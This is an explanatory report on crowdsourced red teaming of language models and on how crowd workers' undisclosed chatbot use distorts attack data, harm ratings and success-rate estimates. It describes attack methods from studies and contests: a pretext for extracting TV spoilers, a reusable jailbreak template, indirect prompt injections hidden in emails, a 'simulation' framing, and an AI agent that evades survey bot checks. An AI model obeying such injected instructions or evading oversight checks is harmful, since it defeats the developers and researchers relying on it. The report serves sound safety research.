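# How reliable is crowdsourced red teaming when the workers use language models?

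## What crowdsourced red teaming is and where workers can use a language model

Red teaming is the practice of trying to make an AI model produce harmful or forbidden output, to find and fix its failures. The name comes from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy and looked for weaknesses in a plan. Computer security specialists later adopted the term for simulated break-ins (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 2026). In its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, the US standards agency NIST defines AI red teaming as a structured exercise that probes a system for flaws "such as inaccurate, harmful, or discriminatory outputs".

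Most of this work concerns language models, programs that produce text in reply to text, such as those behind ChatGPT. An attack is one prompt or conversation that someone writes to make a model fail, and the model being attacked is called the target model. Developers use their own staff, outside experts and software to attack their models. They also hire crowd workers, who are paid by the task or the hour through an online platform or contractor and are not the developer's employees. Anthropic recruited several hundred crowd workers for its 2022 collection of red-team attacks. NIST notes that members of the general public bring their own experience to the task, and that red teaming by the public can work better with large groups.

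Red-teaming work has no standard form. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The expertise organizers asked for ranged from none to a professional license, and the time they allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

A crowd worker who takes on such a task today can easily use a capable chatbot. Some workers use one even when the buyer forbids it, and training-data contractors have dismissed people for doing so. How much harm this does depends on what the buyer wants from the worker, which differs between stages of the job.

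### One attack from start to finish

NIST (2025) ran a pilot evaluation with tasks safe enough to describe in full. In one, the tester tries to get a chatbot either to reveal plot spoilers for a television series or to withhold something harmless, such as which other shows the actors have appeared in. The spoilers stand in for content that needs protecting, such as private information, company secrets or dangerous knowledge.

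Suppose a crowd worker takes on the same task, claims to have seen the whole series, and asks the chatbot to check the answer key for a pub quiz about the last episode. If the target model refuses, the worker can persist or try another approach. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, a Google DeepMind project, encouraged workers to take ten to fifteen turns but let them decide when to stop. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, showed the worker two replies at every turn and asked which was more harmful. This gave the worker two chances per turn to catch a failure and produced a comparison that the developer could use in training.

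Next, someone has to decide whether the attack worked. Often the worker gives a first opinion. NIST asked its testers how many attacks they had tried, how many had succeeded, how much effort it took and what their strategy had been. Separate annotators then labeled the conversations. People may be generous about their own successes, and in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), red teamers could not rate replies to their own prompts.

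*STAR* uses a more elaborate rating procedure than most. Two workers who did not write the attack read the conversation, rate on a four-point scale whether the target model broke the rule in question, and explain their ratings in writing. If their ratings differ by two or more points, a third worker reads the conversation and both explanations and adds their own rating and reasons, and *STAR* keeps all three ratings.

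A reviewer may then audit the work. NIST suggests that experts could verify or modify prompts from the general public. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that teams at OpenAI check which findings violate an existing policy and, where no policy applies, consider writing one.

The process produces a record of the conversation, the type of harm and a rating of its severity, often with notes on how the rater chose that rating. These records become safety data when a developer uses the attacks, replies and ratings to train a model to behave safely or to test whether it does. In a small exercise, one person may do everything up to this point.

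### What the buyer does with the record

The oldest use of red teaming is to find failures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe this as a type of "existence proof", because one working attack shows that the failure can happen, however many attempts came before it. For example, Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers testing the speech mode of OpenAI's GPT-4o found instances where the model imitated the user's own voice. No one needed to know how often this happened to see that it needed fixing.

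For this purpose, the worker has to supply something new. A hundred versions of the pub-quiz request, each about a different series, belong to one attack family, a group of attacks that rely on the same idea however they are worded. Several practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues made the same point about prompts that differ by only a few words. A better measure than the number of attacks is coverage, the share of potentially successful attack families that an exercise has tried. Suppose exactly five tricks get spoilers out of the chatbot: the quiz, a fake translation job, a bet between friends, a request for a sequel, and a question about which actors left the cast. Three hundred attacks split between the quiz and the bet would cover two fifths of the families, while five attacks, one per trick, would cover them all.

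Outside such examples, nobody has a complete list of tricks, so organizers can only check coverage against a plan. Weidinger and colleagues argue that workers with open-ended instructions may drift toward familiar or easy weaknesses, and that this gets worse when pay rewards easily spotted harms. They therefore generated the instructions by computer, giving each worker a random combination of a rule to break, a level of hostility and a use case to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group to target.

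Developers also want to know how often a model fails, usually so that they can compare it with another model or with last year's version. They commonly measure this with the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a human or automated judge counts as having made the target model fail. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this rate is a meaningful estimate only if the tester has specified what counts as success, which population of attack goals is being sampled, and the conditions under which the attackers work. For this purpose, developers need a known kind of sample from the workers more than they need original attacks. If workers wrote all the attacks themselves in spring and half of them were using a chatbot by autumn without saying so, a change in the success rate could come from the attackers as easily as from the target model.

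The number of attempts matters too. If one attempt works with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1 percent and fifty attempts, that comes to about 40 percent. A worker who has a chatbot turn out fifty variants of a request can therefore reach many more goals than a worker who types two. If the buyer counts a goal as reached when any variant works, the rate climbs although the target model is exactly as safe as before. (Variants of one idea are not really independent, so the formula overstates the effect, but the direction is right.)

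Errors in judging distort the rate in a way that more data cannot cure. Write α for the true share of successful attacks, TPR for the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of acceptable replies that the judge wrongly flags. The measured rate will on average be

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both fail on half of the attacks and the judge is right about 80 percent of each model's replies, yet the measured failure rates are 60 and 46 percent. This happens, for instance, if the judge catches 90 percent of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30 percent of its acceptable replies. For the second model, the corresponding figures are 76 and 16 percent. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) also warns that inconsistent judging makes safety claims hard to compare. Judging could be inconsistent if only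 some of the raters in a crowd use a chatbot.

Finally, developers use the conversations and ratings to train a model to be safer, or to train a harm classifier, a program that sorts text into harmful and acceptable. For this use, the buyer is paying for human judgment. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' choices between pairs of replies. They used those choices to train a preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is, and then used its scores to train a chatbot.

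This part of the job requires a human, but on specialized subjects a human rating can also be worthless. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that a rater who knows nothing about nuclear reactors may have no real opinion on whether a technical answer about them is dangerous, but will fill in a number anyway.

### Where a language model can enter

Almost every stage consists of reading and writing text, so workers can use a chatbot in almost all of them. A worker writing attacks can ask it for an idea or a finished attack, or paste in a failed attempt and ask for a rewording. A rater can paste in the conversation and copy the chatbot's verdict, or decide quickly and have the chatbot write the justification. A reviewer with a long queue can use it to check the other workers' submissions.

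The most useful vocabulary for describing how workers use a model comes from online behavioral research, where people take surveys and play experimental games for pay. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) distinguish partial mediation from full delegation. In partial mediation, a participant uses a model for some aspect of the task, such as translation or wording. In full delegation, an AI agent reads the study, clicks through it and answers with little or no human oversight. The researchers regard the two as ends of a scale with no clear cutoffs.

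In red teaming, a Spanish speaker who thinks up the pub quiz and has a chatbot translate it into English would be using the chatbot for editing help. Full substitution would be a worker who asks the chatbot for a way to get spoilers and pastes in its answer. Rewording falls between the two, since a new phrasing sometimes carries a new idea. Even pure editing can be a problem if the buyer wants to know how the target model handles ordinary people's writing, because polished prompts won't test that.

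A buyer who supplies the software and logs its use can tell the software's words from the worker's, however much of the work the software does. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) describes a tool of this kind for application developers, who are not crowd workers. The tool proposes test inputs and runs them through the target model. The developer marks the failures and writes a short reason, and the tool keeps all the labels. A buyer of red teaming could use a similar tool and log who wrote what, then analyze the software's words and the worker's separately, or discard one set.

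Undisclosed model use is a worker's use of a language model when the buyer has not allowed it or does not know about it. Its prevalence can be measured as the share of workers who use a model or the share of submissions a model helped produce, and the two can differ widely. If 10 of 100 workers use a chatbot to produce half of all submitted attacks, prevalence is 10 percent of workers but 50 percent of submissions.

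### What the buyer loses

If an attack written by a language model works, it still exposes a failure, and the developer can fix that failure without knowing who wrote the attack. The objection is mostly that developers can run automated attacks themselves, so they may be paying a worker for something their own software would have found. But a worker who steers a chatbot well might also achieve more than either would alone, which would benefit the developer.

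When a worker copies a rating from a chatbot, the buyer doesn't find out whether a person considers the reply harmful. The buyer gets the output of a chatbot it could have queried directly. The copied rating may well match what most people would have said, but the buyer can't tell that from the rating alone.

Justifications copied from a language model can mislead other workers. In *STAR*, a third rater weighs the reasons that the first two gave, and could be swayed by a fluent argument that neither of them believed. A reviewer who consults the same chatbot as the rater is also likely to accept the rater's mistakes.

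Contamination is the presence of model-generated text or ratings in data that people take to be human. If a hundred workers rate whether a reply spoils the ending of a series, and thirty copy their rating from a chatbot, the buyer gets a file that is labeled as a hundred human ratings but contains only seventy.

Homogenization happens when workers who rely on the same or similar models produce increasingly similar output. Without a model, twenty workers might frame their attacks as a quiz, a bet, a translation job and a few things no one had thought of. If all twenty ask a chatbot for a plan, fifteen may pose as screenwriters doing research. Each of those attacks may be competent and may even succeed, but the group covers fewer kinds of attack.

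Raters who use the same language model can give similar ratings, which buyers can mistake for a sign of quality. Buyers often check ratings by inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same item the same rating, usually corrected for chance. The corrected figure, kappa, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Two raters who agree on 80 percent of replies, where chance alone would give 50 percent, have a kappa of 0.6. If both copy their ratings from the same chatbot, their kappa can approach 1, the highest possible score, even though neither rater judged the replies. Peer prediction, which scores workers without an answer key by how informative their answers are about other workers' answers, also has to account for this kind of agreement.

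## What collections of crowd-written attacks show

Judging how chatbots have changed red teaming requires attacks that people wrote before chatbots were common. Anthropic's 2022 collection comes close. Ganguli and colleagues gathered its 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some workers may have used other language models that were already available, but it's unlikely that many did. All the evidence in this section comes from red teaming. The two oldest collections come from paid crowd workers, and the later ones from hobbyists, security researchers and people competing for prizes.

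### The Anthropic collection

The attackers were 324 workers in the United States, 307 recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, another platform for online work. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Both groups had instructions to get an AI assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and they chose their own topics. Workers wrote a short description of their plan before each attack and rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 afterward.

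Ganguli and colleagues randomly assigned the workers to twelve target models without telling them which one they were attacking. The models came in three sizes and four types: a plain language model, one prompted with examples of good behavior, one that drafted sixteen replies and showed only the two least harmful, and one trained to produce replies that a preference model scored as harmless. Random assignment keeps the most skilled attackers from concentrating on one model. But it can't have covered all twelve models from the start, because the researchers built the last two types using earlier attacks on the prompted models. The workers may have improved by the time those types were ready.

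Workers rated about 35 percent of their attacks as successful. By their ratings, the models that filtered their own drafts were the hardest to attack, and model size made no clear difference. By the preference model's scores, the fourth type became harder to attack as it grew, but the workers' ratings don't confirm this. The researchers had trained that type to get good scores from the same preference model, and they acknowledge that they expected it to do well.

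About 50 workers wrote roughly 80 percent of the attacks, averaging about 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Some workers also obtained much more harmful replies than others. To check whether a few people had driven the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model that gave each worker a separate baseline and adjusted for the platform and the harmfulness of the worker's plan. The main differences between target models remained. This supports the comparison between models, but it doesn't improve coverage, because a statistical adjustment can't add attacks that nobody wrote.

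Some workers, possibly prolific ones, used a template that asked for an insulting word for some target, beginning with a given letter, and changed the target and the letter each time. Ten targets and 26 letters make 260 attacks. At five conversations per set, a worker would earn at least $390 from one idea if all of them were accepted. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the pay, since Mechanical Turk workers earn more by finishing more tasks per hour. They left these attacks in the public dataset and warned users that many were redundant.

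Raters also often disagreed about how successful an attack was. The researchers drew 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest model of the fourth type, and had three other workers rate each one on the scale the attacker had used. Across all four raters, Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no, counting a 3 or 4 as success. Part of that rise is unsurprising, because on the full scale a 3 and a 4 count as disagreement just as much as a 0 and a 4 do. Leaving out the attacker's rating raised kappa again, to 0.55. So attackers judged success somewhat differently from workers who only read the attacks, though kappa doesn't measure whether attackers gave higher ratings.

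Even careful workers would probably have disagreed sometimes, because they had no definition of harm to apply and some attacks asked for technical instructions that only a chemist or a weapons expert could have assessed. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field still has no standard way to measure success.

Despite its size, the collection also had gaps. Anthropic staff informally testing attacks got harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the released dataset contained no successful attacks of this type. The researchers also saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on code and could write it. By contrast, one cluster of 916 attacks sought people's personal information. The researchers had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity and were unsure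 afterward whether they had struck the right balance.

### The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data

An older and smaller collection, the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, had some of the same problems. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers chat with Facebook's research chatbots and try to goad them into unsafe replies. The data contains 5,784 conversations of fourteen turns each. Workers marked each chatbot reply as safe or unsafe right after receiving it and guessed what share of the population would find it unsafe. Three other people then checked the labels.

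In a separate task, at least three new workers per message sorted the messages by type of offensive language. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.41 for the type of offensive language and 0.53 for whether a message was offensive at all. Agreement was similar among Anthropic's raters two years later, though the task and statistic were different. Xu and colleagues note that similar studies of offensive language had found similar levels. They also acknowledge that they chose test examples on which several raters agreed, which could leave out remarks that offend only a minority.

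They also warn against ranking the chatbots by how often workers broke them, because the workers' experience and skill varied during the collection. For their own comparison, they used a fixed set of 180 conversations. Each chatbot replied to the same excerpts, and workers judged the replies. This removes differences between attackers but tests the chatbots only against old attacks.

Crowd-written attacks can stay in use for years. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025) lists the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, published five years earlier, among the material that organizers gave participants for developing and testing their systems. A fault in a collection, whatever its source, can therefore affect systems built years later.

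Repetition, heavy dependence on a few people and doubtful ratings therefore all predate ChatGPT. If a buyer finds three hundred versions of one request in this month's delivery, they may have come from a chatbot, or from someone who understood the pay scheme and used a spreadsheet to produce them. Low agreement between raters isn't evidence of chatbot use either, and on a task like Anthropic's, a kappa of 0.9 would be more suspicious.

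### How much information clustered attacks carry

Repetition and concentration make estimates of attack success rates less precise, and buyers can calculate by how much. Suppose a buyer estimates a success rate from *n* attacks, with *m* from each worker. Attacks by the same worker tend to succeed or fail together because they share the worker's skill, habits and favorite tricks. The correlation between the results of two attacks by the same worker, *r*, is 0 when one result doesn't help predict the other, and 1 when all of a worker's attacks have the same result, so that any after the first add no information.

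With independent attacks, the variance of the estimated rate is σ²/*n*, where σ² is the variance of a single result. With clusters, each attack is also correlated with *m* − 1 others, and the variance becomes

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

Statisticians call the factor on the right the design effect. Dividing the number of attacks by it gives the number of independent attacks that would carry the same information:

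*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

If 50 workers write 20 attacks each and *r* is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so the 1,000 attacks are equivalent to about 208 independent ones. Getting more attacks from the same workers barely helps. If each wrote 100, the 5,000 attacks would be equivalent to about 240 independent ones, and no number of attacks from these workers would bring the figure above 250, the number of workers divided by *r*. If 250 workers wrote four attacks each, the total would still be 1,000, but it would be equivalent to 625 independent attacks.

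When some workers write far more than others, *m* should be an average that weights each worker's total by its size. For the Anthropic collection, if 50 workers wrote 623 attacks each and the other 274 wrote 28 each, that average is about 504. The 38,961 attacks would then be equivalent to about 1,500 independent ones if *r* is 0.05, and to fewer than 400 if *r* is 0.2. These figures are only illustrative, since the real correlation could be quite different.

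The formula applies to an overall rate. A comparison between two target models is affected much less if the same workers attack both, because each worker's skill then influences both results and largely cancels out. The formula also doesn't measure coverage, since fifty workers with independent results could all be using the same trick.

Chatbots complicate the calculation because they can make different workers' attacks correlated. Suppose all 50 workers take ideas from one chatbot, which raises the correlation between attacks by different workers from 0 to 0.05. Each attack has 980 counterparts by other workers, so the design effect rises by 980 × 0.05, or 49, from 4.8 to 53.8. The 1,000 attacks then provide only as much information as about 19 independent ones. A buyer who knows who wrote each attack can allow for clustering by worker, but clusters created by a chatbot span accounts and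 aren't labeled in the data.

### Automation on Crucible

Crucible is a free website, run by the security company Dreadnode, where people practice attacking AI systems by solving puzzles, such as getting a language model to reveal a hidden string of text. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 of these puzzles, made between February 2024 and March 2025. Users could type their attempts into a chat window or send them with their own programs, for which the site supplied sample code. Because the site allowed automation, this situation differs from undisclosed model use.

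The researchers inferred automation from the logs. They grouped each user's attempts on a puzzle into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. A session with over 1,000 attempts, or more than 40 within a minute, counted as automated, and one with ten or fewer attempts counted as manual. They trained a classifier on these clear cases and on 159 hand-labeled sessions. Two language models then read the full text of the sessions that the classifier rated as likely automated. GPT-4o flagged 881 of them as automated and Claude 3.7 flagged 580, so the two models differed on at least 301 sessions.

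The final count was 868 automated sessions out of 19,823, or 4.4 percent. One flag was supposed to be enough to count a session as automated, which should have produced at least 881. Mulla and colleagues think their method is more likely to mistake regular human work for automation than to miss automation.

Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5 percent of the time, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked entirely by hand. Users relied on automation alone in 160 of the 347 user-puzzle pairs that involved any automation, and they solved 76.9 percent of those. In the other 187, they combined automation with manual work and solved 63.1 percent.

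How common automation was depends on what one counts. Mulla and colleagues give a figure of 5.2 percent, which they describe in one place as a share of users and in another as a share of attacks. It is probably neither. The user counts for the 30 puzzles add up to 6,627, and 347 is 5.2 percent of that, so the figure appears to be the share of user–puzzle pairings. The share of attempts could be several times higher. Manual sessions averaged 8 attempts, which accounts for about 152,000 of the total and leaves up to 30 percent for automated sessions. (The reported average of 472.5 attempts per automated session can't hold for all 868, because it would imply more attempts than the dataset contains.)

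The difference in success is too large to dismiss, but automation may not have caused all of it. Users chose their own method, and those who wrote a program were presumably more skilled or more determined than average. The program also gave them many more tries, and one user's program failed 613 times before it got the hidden text. People who worked by hand were often quicker when they did succeed, with a median of 1.5 minutes against 11.6, but this comparison is also biased, because few people will write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes.

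The 5.2 percent can't be used to estimate how many red teamers use chatbots, because automation in this study doesn't mean using a language model. A short program can swap words in and out of a sentence without one, and a user who pastes a chatbot's ideas into the chat window one by one, pausing to read the replies, would look manual.

### Prize competitions in 2025 and 2026

Large public competitions have since produced far more attacks than any paid crowd. Their published results focus on which attacks worked and give mostly indirect evidence of how people made them.

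*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest that the company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people tried to get AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email or looking up records, to break their rules. They made 1.8 million attempts, about 900 each, and more than 62,000 succeeded. That is about 3.4 percent of attempts. The published average is 12.7 percent because the organizers divided successes by user sessions instead. AI systems judged the attacks first, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes handled appeals.

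Contestants competed for $171,800 in prizes, awarded partly for how many successes they had and how quickly, and they reused attacks that worked. The researchers found groups of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded on at least five tasks and at least two models. One was a ready-made text into which an attacker could insert any harmful request. When the researchers tried it on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, it worked on 58 percent of the tasks. This resembles the templates of 2022, except that Anthropic's workers were paid for finishing a conversation whether or not the attack worked. The contestants had a reason to repeat only successful attacks, so their repetition at least shows how far one weakness extends.

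Prize rules can also encourage people to make small changes, such as trimming an attack that already works. The human contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gave $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and a competitor could take the prize from someone else by finding a shorter one.

A later Gray Swan contest shows how hard it is to remove repetition afterward. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They removed duplicates by computing a digital fingerprint of each attack and keeping one copy per target model and task, which left 271,588 attempts by 464 people. This method catches only exact copies, because altering a single character changes the fingerprint. The researchers knew that some participants had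 submitted many variations on one strategy, but they left these in because they saw no clearly right way to handle them.

The 50 most active people in this contest, 11 percent of the total, accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. At Anthropic, about 15 percent of the workers had produced 80 percent of the attacks. This similarity makes concentration a poor sign of chatbot use. Chatbots may still have affected concentration, because the two groups also differed in pay, skill and purpose.

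Having a few people write many of the attacks can also help. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of attacks that worked across several tasks and models with minimal changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. The largest group, which presented the situation to the agent as a simulation, succeeded on 21 of 41 tasks and nine models. A buyer who limited each contributor to twenty attacks to reduce the design effect might have stopped the person behind this group before they found it.

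Microsoft and its partners tried to prevent repetition while their contest was still running, as described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant. They made 461,640 submissions, of which only 208,095 were distinct. Some of the repeats were sensible, since the first phase had 40 levels with different models and defenses, and an email that failed on one might work on another. For the second phase, the organizers added a filter that blocked first-phase attacks and close paraphrases of them, so participants had to write attacks that were new, or at least different enough to get past it.

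Abdelnabi and colleagues also sorted the finished collection by wording, using two methods. The first divided it into 500 groups, the twenty largest of which held between 1,000 and 3,000 prompts each. The second found 198 groups and left 92,615 prompts unassigned because they were not similar enough to any group. The researchers take this as evidence of variety. It is good evidence of varied wording but not of many attack families, because both methods grouped prompts by their words.

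Some of the prompts that the researchers call human-written may have come from a language model. ChatGPT had been available for two years by the time of the contest, and it could have produced fifty rewordings of an email in a minute. The public records list the team and time of each submission, so we can measure how concentrated the submissions were and spot bursts of activity, but we can't tell whether participants wrote the text themselves or pasted it in.

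## How many crowd workers use language models, and how it is measured

Estimates of language model use among crowd workers range from 1 percent of submissions to 84 percent of workers. The estimates differ mostly because researchers counted different things, recruited in different places and looked for model use in different ways. Participants in these studies summarized medical abstracts, answered surveys or took part in behavioral experiments. None of the studies observed red teamers, so any conclusion about red teaming is inferred from other kinds of crowd work.

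The studies also differed in whether they looked for workers who used a language model for part of a task or workers who handed the whole task to an AI agent. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) further separates agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link from agents that operate inside a platform without a person. (Rothschild has advised the platform Prolific, and another of the five authors works there.) A red teamer who pastes a chatbot's idea into the target model's window isn't using an agent, so tests designed to catch agents can miss this.

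### Text classifiers and keystroke records

To build a text classifier, researchers collect human-written and model-written texts for the same task. They train the classifier to tell the two apart, test it on examples they held back, and run it on new submissions. The classifier gives each submission a probability of being model-written, and the researchers choose the threshold for counting it as such.

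Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. They paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense an abstract from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to about 100 words. They chose this task partly because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the share of workers using one was likely to be high. Their human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 good summaries from an earlier study. Their ChatGPT examples were 320 summaries it wrote from the workers' instructions. The classifier correctly labeled 99 percent of the summaries held back from training, or 97 percent when it had not been trained on any text about the same abstract. GPTZero, a commercial detector, recognized only six of ten ChatGPT summaries.

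The researchers then ran the classifier on 46 new summaries by 44 workers. It rated 21 of them, or 46 percent, as more likely than not to be synthetic, and 15, or 33 percent, as at least 98 percent likely to be. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at 31 to 61 percent for the higher estimate and 20 to 45 percent for the lower one. The intervals also don't account for the classifier's mistakes, which could be more frequent on ordinary workers' writing than on the good summaries used in training.

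As a check, the researchers had recorded every keystroke, copy and paste, which a script in the task's web page can do. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries, but pasting alone is weak evidence of language model use because the text often came from the abstract itself. Text pasted from elsewhere is more suspicious, and the classifier had labeled as synthetic 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that had little overlap with the abstract. It had also labeled all five fully typed summaries as human, but five is a small sample. A classifier that wrongly flagged 40 percent of human summaries would still flag none of the five about one time in thirteen.

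Later studies have relied more on keystrokes. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, examined three studies with 928 participants on Prolific between May and July 2025. They flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final text to see whether they could have typed it. About 9 percent of participants submitted answers they apparently hadn't typed, despite measures to deter this. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others, so a buyer who screens for quality would tend to keep them.

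A keystroke log can't show whether pasted text came from a chatbot, a website or a friend, and Asher and colleagues count all of these as outsourcing. Buschmann (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Text in Online Survey Responses*, tested whether the way a computer encodes quotation marks could help identify text pasted from a chatbot. Neither method helps when a worker retypes a chatbot's answer or copies its rating by clicking a button.

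### Self-reports and donated chat histories

Asking workers is cheaper, but the answers vary a lot even on one platform. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34 percent of Prolific participants reported using a language model for open-ended survey questions. Newer workers and college graduates were among those more likely to report it, according to Stanford's business school. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) describes a German pilot on Prolific in which 6 percent of participants reported using AI to generate answers or pick multiple-choice options. Another 21 percent or so reported using it for small language corrections, and 73 percent reported no use. If the pilot had asked only about "using AI", it could have reported 27 percent.

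Workers may also hide their use for fear of losing pay or their account. A list experiment lets them admit it without identifying themselves. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers for *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026). They asked about a fifth of the workers directly whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a Prolific study. The rest saw two lists of harmless statements and reported how many on each list were true, but not which ones. For each worker, the researchers added a statement about using AI this way to one of the lists at random, so they had counts for each list with and without it. If a list's average count is 1.50 without that statement and 1.64 with it, about 14 percent of workers must have counted it as true.

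The direct question gave an estimate of 11.3 percent and the lists gave 14.2 percent. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment provides no clear evidence that workers were hiding their use of language models.

Both figures are probably too low, judging by the second half of the same study. Sehgal and colleagues recruited people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had already donated their chat histories to other research. They matched the times of the chats to these workers' Prolific records, which gave them 408 workers and 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. For 12,564 of the submissions, the worker had written to ChatGPT while the task was open. The researchers used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had supplied content in those exchanges that could answer part of the task. Its classifications matched a human reader's for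 88 percent of a sample of 100 such submissions.

By this count, 68 percent of the workers had used ChatGPT for an answer at least once, but this affected only 7,100 submissions, or 1 percent. The share of submissions is so small because the workers averaged about 1,750 each. About 63 percent of the workers in the general survey used ChatGPT weekly. If two thirds of those had used it for a study at least once, that would be over 40 percent of everyone surveyed, three times the list experiment's estimate. The donors may not be typical, but forgetting could explain much of the gap, since someone who asked ChatGPT for help twice in three years may not remember it when surveyed.

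The 21 heaviest users of language models, 5 percent of the workers, accounted for 64 percent of the affected submissions, or about 217 each. Without them, the rate falls from 1 percent to 0.4 percent. A buyer could therefore get almost no contamination in one batch and a lot in the next, depending on whether a few people accept the job.

The 1 percent is an average over more than 127,000 studies, some of which gave workers little reason to consult a chatbot. It leaves out other AI services, which 76 percent of the donors used at least monthly, and any ChatGPT conversations that workers had deleted. These omissions lower the figure, but the study included only regular ChatGPT users, which raises it. Sehgal and colleagues don't know which effect is larger. They found no increase over the three years.

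Two other findings bear on harm ratings. About 53 percent of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's free-text detector doesn't check, and 55 percent involved attitudes, preferences, evaluations or other personal answers, for which a buyer has the most reason to want a person. Researchers paid for 99.6 percent of the affected submissions, about the same share as for the rest. Among the affected submissions with a payment decision, 60 had a chat history showing that the instructions prohibited AI, and researchers paid for all of them.

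### Questions aimed at AI, and human readers

Survey designers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree" on a certain line, to catch people who aren't reading. Language models usually pass these checks because they process every line. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that answered coherently throughout a survey and evaded existing detection methods.

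Newer questions exploit differences between people and models. Some contain instructions in transparent text, which a person can't see but an agent reading the page may follow. Others, called reverse shibboleths, ask for something that a model can do but hardly any person can, so a correct answer suggests that it came from a model. Still others use sound or video. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an experiment in which 98 percent of Prolific respondents passed a video check, compared with 17 percent of AI agents.

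Tests meant to detect AI agents need to be tried on people known to be human. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. Some tests caught almost no agents, and others wrongly flagged more than 16 percent of the humans. The five that worked were typing patterns, a reverse shibboleth (a question that AI can answer but most people can't), two hidden instructions and Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how a visitor behaves on a page. Every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one of these five, compared with only 2.4 percent of the humans.

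On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed tests for detecting AI agents ranged from 6 percent on Prolific to 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. Sophisticated agents could have passed, but the researchers doubt that many did. An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that passed every time, but it took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. The researchers acknowledge that their tests may not detect people who only consult a chatbot.

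An earlier study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026), found far fewer agents. It recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents or bots among 11 to 16 percent of those on Mechanical Turk and at most 1 percent elsewhere. The flagged responses were poor, while chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. This suggests that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts rather than language models. Prolific funded the study, employs two of its authors and owns the detector. In a trial, the detector correctly classified all 125 AI responses and all 124 human ones, but Westwood told Retraction Watch, for *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), that outsiders can't verify the findings because Prolific hasn't given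 them access to the detector. The later study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues used published tests and also ranked Prolific best and Mechanical Turk worst.

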